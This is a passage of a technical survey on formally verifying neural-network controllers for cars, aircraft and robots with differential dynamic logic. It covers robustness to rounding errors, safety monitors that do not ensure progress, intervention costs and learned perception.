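The highway study found a similar gap between testing and proof. Its first network had 14,917 regions of violations, and simulations started from them produced 538 crashes even with the normal traffic model. Prebet and colleagues then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, and made the other cars start emergency stops more often during training. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car, but the verifier found 11,059 regions of violations, and simulations started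 from them produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car.

A few of the crashes came from the simulator, which computes motion in small time steps. In 40 of the braking cases, the car crashed even if it made an emergency stop, although the dL proof shows that braking is safe. These crashes disappeared when the steps were shorter, but almost all the crashes that the network caused remained.

### Rounding and other small errors

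VerSAILLE treats the network's output as an exact real number, but a computer rounds it and an engine or brake carries it out imperfectly. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends the method to such errors by posing a game in dGL. Angel chooses an action from the envelope, and Demon adds errors up to a fixed size (the paper swaps these usual names). An envelope is robust if Angel can win this game.

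A proved envelope may fail this test. In one of their examples, a robot is at distance p from a wall and can only drive towards it. When p is 0, the robot has to stand still, and the slightest error in its speed then causes a collision. Extra caution doesn't help, because further errors could push the robot up to the wall again. Letting the robot reverse solves the problem.

A formula replaces the network and sets the robot's speed towards the wall to 9.5 − 100/(p + 10), where p is its distance from the wall. The robot makes a decision at least once per second. At the wall, it backs away at 0.5. If it reads its distance there as 0.25 instead of 0, it chooses a speed of about −0.256. If its actual speed is also off by 0.25, it moves at about −0.006, so it still backs away. With 10 in place of 9.5, the formula is safe only if there are no errors.

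Their analysis also found that the cruise control envelope from the VerSAILLE study relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate, so any shortfall invalidated the proof. They revised the envelope and proved it safe and robust. They then verified a cruise control network with 256 ReLUs, which took 9.3 minutes with errors and 2 minutes without. The two safe aircraft networks remained safe under small errors, and verifying them took about 27 and 19 minutes.

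Another tool turned the networks into code for programmable chips, using just enough bits per number to keep the rounding error within the proved bound. The aircraft networks required up to 42 bits per number.

These successors still build on envelopes proved in dL. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) belongs to a separate line of work that models neural-network-controlled systems in discrete time and does not use dL.

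### A safe car that never arrives

A safety monitor rejects dangerous actions but does not ensure progress toward the goal. If the network in the driving game always proposes an acceleration of 0, the car stays at the start and the monitor accepts every proposal. Braking as a fallback does not help, since a car that brakes after every rejected proposal may also stop permanently. Bohrer and Platzer's reach-avoid theorem no longer guarantees arrival when a network may replace the strategy's moves with any other safe moves.

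The convergence rule suggests a remedy. What follows is reasoning from that rule, not a published result or a tested design. A monitor can demand of the network what the rule demands of Angel's strategy, with d as the minimum drop in the metric M:

- Accept a proposal if J will hold after the round and M will have dropped by at least d, whatever Demon does.
- Otherwise use the strategy's own action, which meets both conditions.

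Every round then lowers M by at least d, regardless of who chose the action. If M starts at 100 and d is 0.5, the game ends within 200 rounds.

The vehicle in the Kaisar example sets its speed directly. Suppose the goal is at 100 metres and each round lasts between 0.25 and 0.5 seconds. At x = 80, a safety monitor accepts any speed from 0 to 40 metres per second. To cover at least half a metre even in the shortest round, the vehicle must drive at 2 or more, so the stricter monitor accepts speeds from 2 to 40. If the network outputs any other speed, the strategy uses 40. The accepted range stays nonempty until the vehicle is within a metre of the goal.

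Without the minimum drop, the network could propose speeds of 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, and the vehicle would never cover more than 2 metres in total.

For a car that cannot change its speed instantly, J also has to come from the reach-avoid proof, not the safety proof. In the earlier velocity envelope, the speed at x = 80 must be between about 7.8 and 8.9. Suppose the car is driving at 7.9 there and the network proposes braking at 2. This is safe, but after half a second the speed would be 6.9, just below the envelope's minimum at the new position, and the strategy's proof would no longer apply. The stricter monitor therefore rejects the proposal, though it would accept braking at 1.

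A strict progress requirement also rules out harmless waiting. For the vehicle that sets its speed directly, the monitor could allow the network 50 rounds without progress and count them down. The metric would then be the remaining allowance plus the number of progress rounds still needed. It drops in every round, and the limit rises from 200 rounds to 250.

Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues come close to this in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, but they do not monitor progress. They call a vehicle's state safe only if the vehicle can still reach its next waypoint with the right position and heading. They prove in dL that a safe action exists in every safe state until the vehicle arrives, and that safe actions lead only to safe states. But their definition sets no minimum speed, so a vehicle that stops on the way remains safe forever.

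Mitsch proposes using the progress measure from a liveness proof as part of the reward, so that the agent earns more for progressing faster than the proof requires. This encourages progress during training but does not guarantee it afterwards.

### The cost of frequent intervention

Every intervention replaces a learned decision with one that an engineer designed to be easy to prove. If the monitor intervenes most of the time, the fallback is effectively the controller, and the benefits of learning disappear. Mitsch adds that filtering during training limits the search for better behaviour to already verified actions.

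A less drastic response to a rejected proposal can reduce the loss of performance. For the car at x = 80 with a speed of 10, the monitor rejects an acceleration of 2 but allows any value up to just under 1.75. Full braking would lower the speed to 8 in half a second, while an acceleration of 1.7 would raise it to 10.85 and still satisfy the monitor. Justified speculative control takes a similar approach for networks with a short list of actions.

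The envelope can also be too strict. Kopylov and colleagues found their first safety condition too conservative in practice, so they had to relax it and revise the proofs. Their monitor then worked well in a simulation with simple steering, which resembled the dL model, but they concluded that the real vehicle, a military off-road buggy, would need a more accurate model.

Lin and colleagues instead use a monitor that lets a car temporarily violate long-term safety as long as it remains safe in the short term. A fallback controller then steers the car back to a state that is safe in the long term. This avoids some interventions, but it requires that the car be able to recover.

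Training can also reduce how often the network needs correction. Mitsch describes a reward that includes a numerical version of the monitor, which measures how far an action is from being unsafe. The agent loses reward for an action that would make a later collision inevitable unless the fallback intervened, so it can learn from the mistake without crashing. Verification can then show where the network still violates the monitor's condition, and the system can keep its filter for those regions.

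### Learned perception

CdGL's players see the exact state, and the aircraft and highway networks receive positions and speeds as numbers. A car with cameras has to estimate these numbers, often with another neural network. If the estimate is wrong, even a proved monitor may approve a dangerous action.

Hunt and colleagues assume that their detector places every object within a distance ε of its true position, so the dL model can keep the agent at least ε further from each obstacle. They trained the detector on artificial images, made by pasting a single picture of each object onto a background at different positions and angles. This worked in their simple simulations, but they do not prove the bound ε for the detector. If the detector misses an obstacle entirely, the assumption fails however large ε is.

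The safety theorem also needs more than this bound. It covers the detected positions, so the safety condition must include a margin for the true ones. The proof also assumes that the detected positions move as the dL model predicts. If the error changes from one image to the next, a stationary obstacle can appear to jump by up to 2ε, which a model with a fixed obstacle does not allow. The model must therefore include the changing error as well as the margin.

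A game can let Demon choose the estimate, as with any other sensor error. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert apply such errors before the controller acts. A proof of this kind shows how much error the controller can tolerate, but not that a learned detector stays within that limit. Hunt and colleagues suggest testing detectors with methods from adversarial robustness, the study of small input changes that fool a network.
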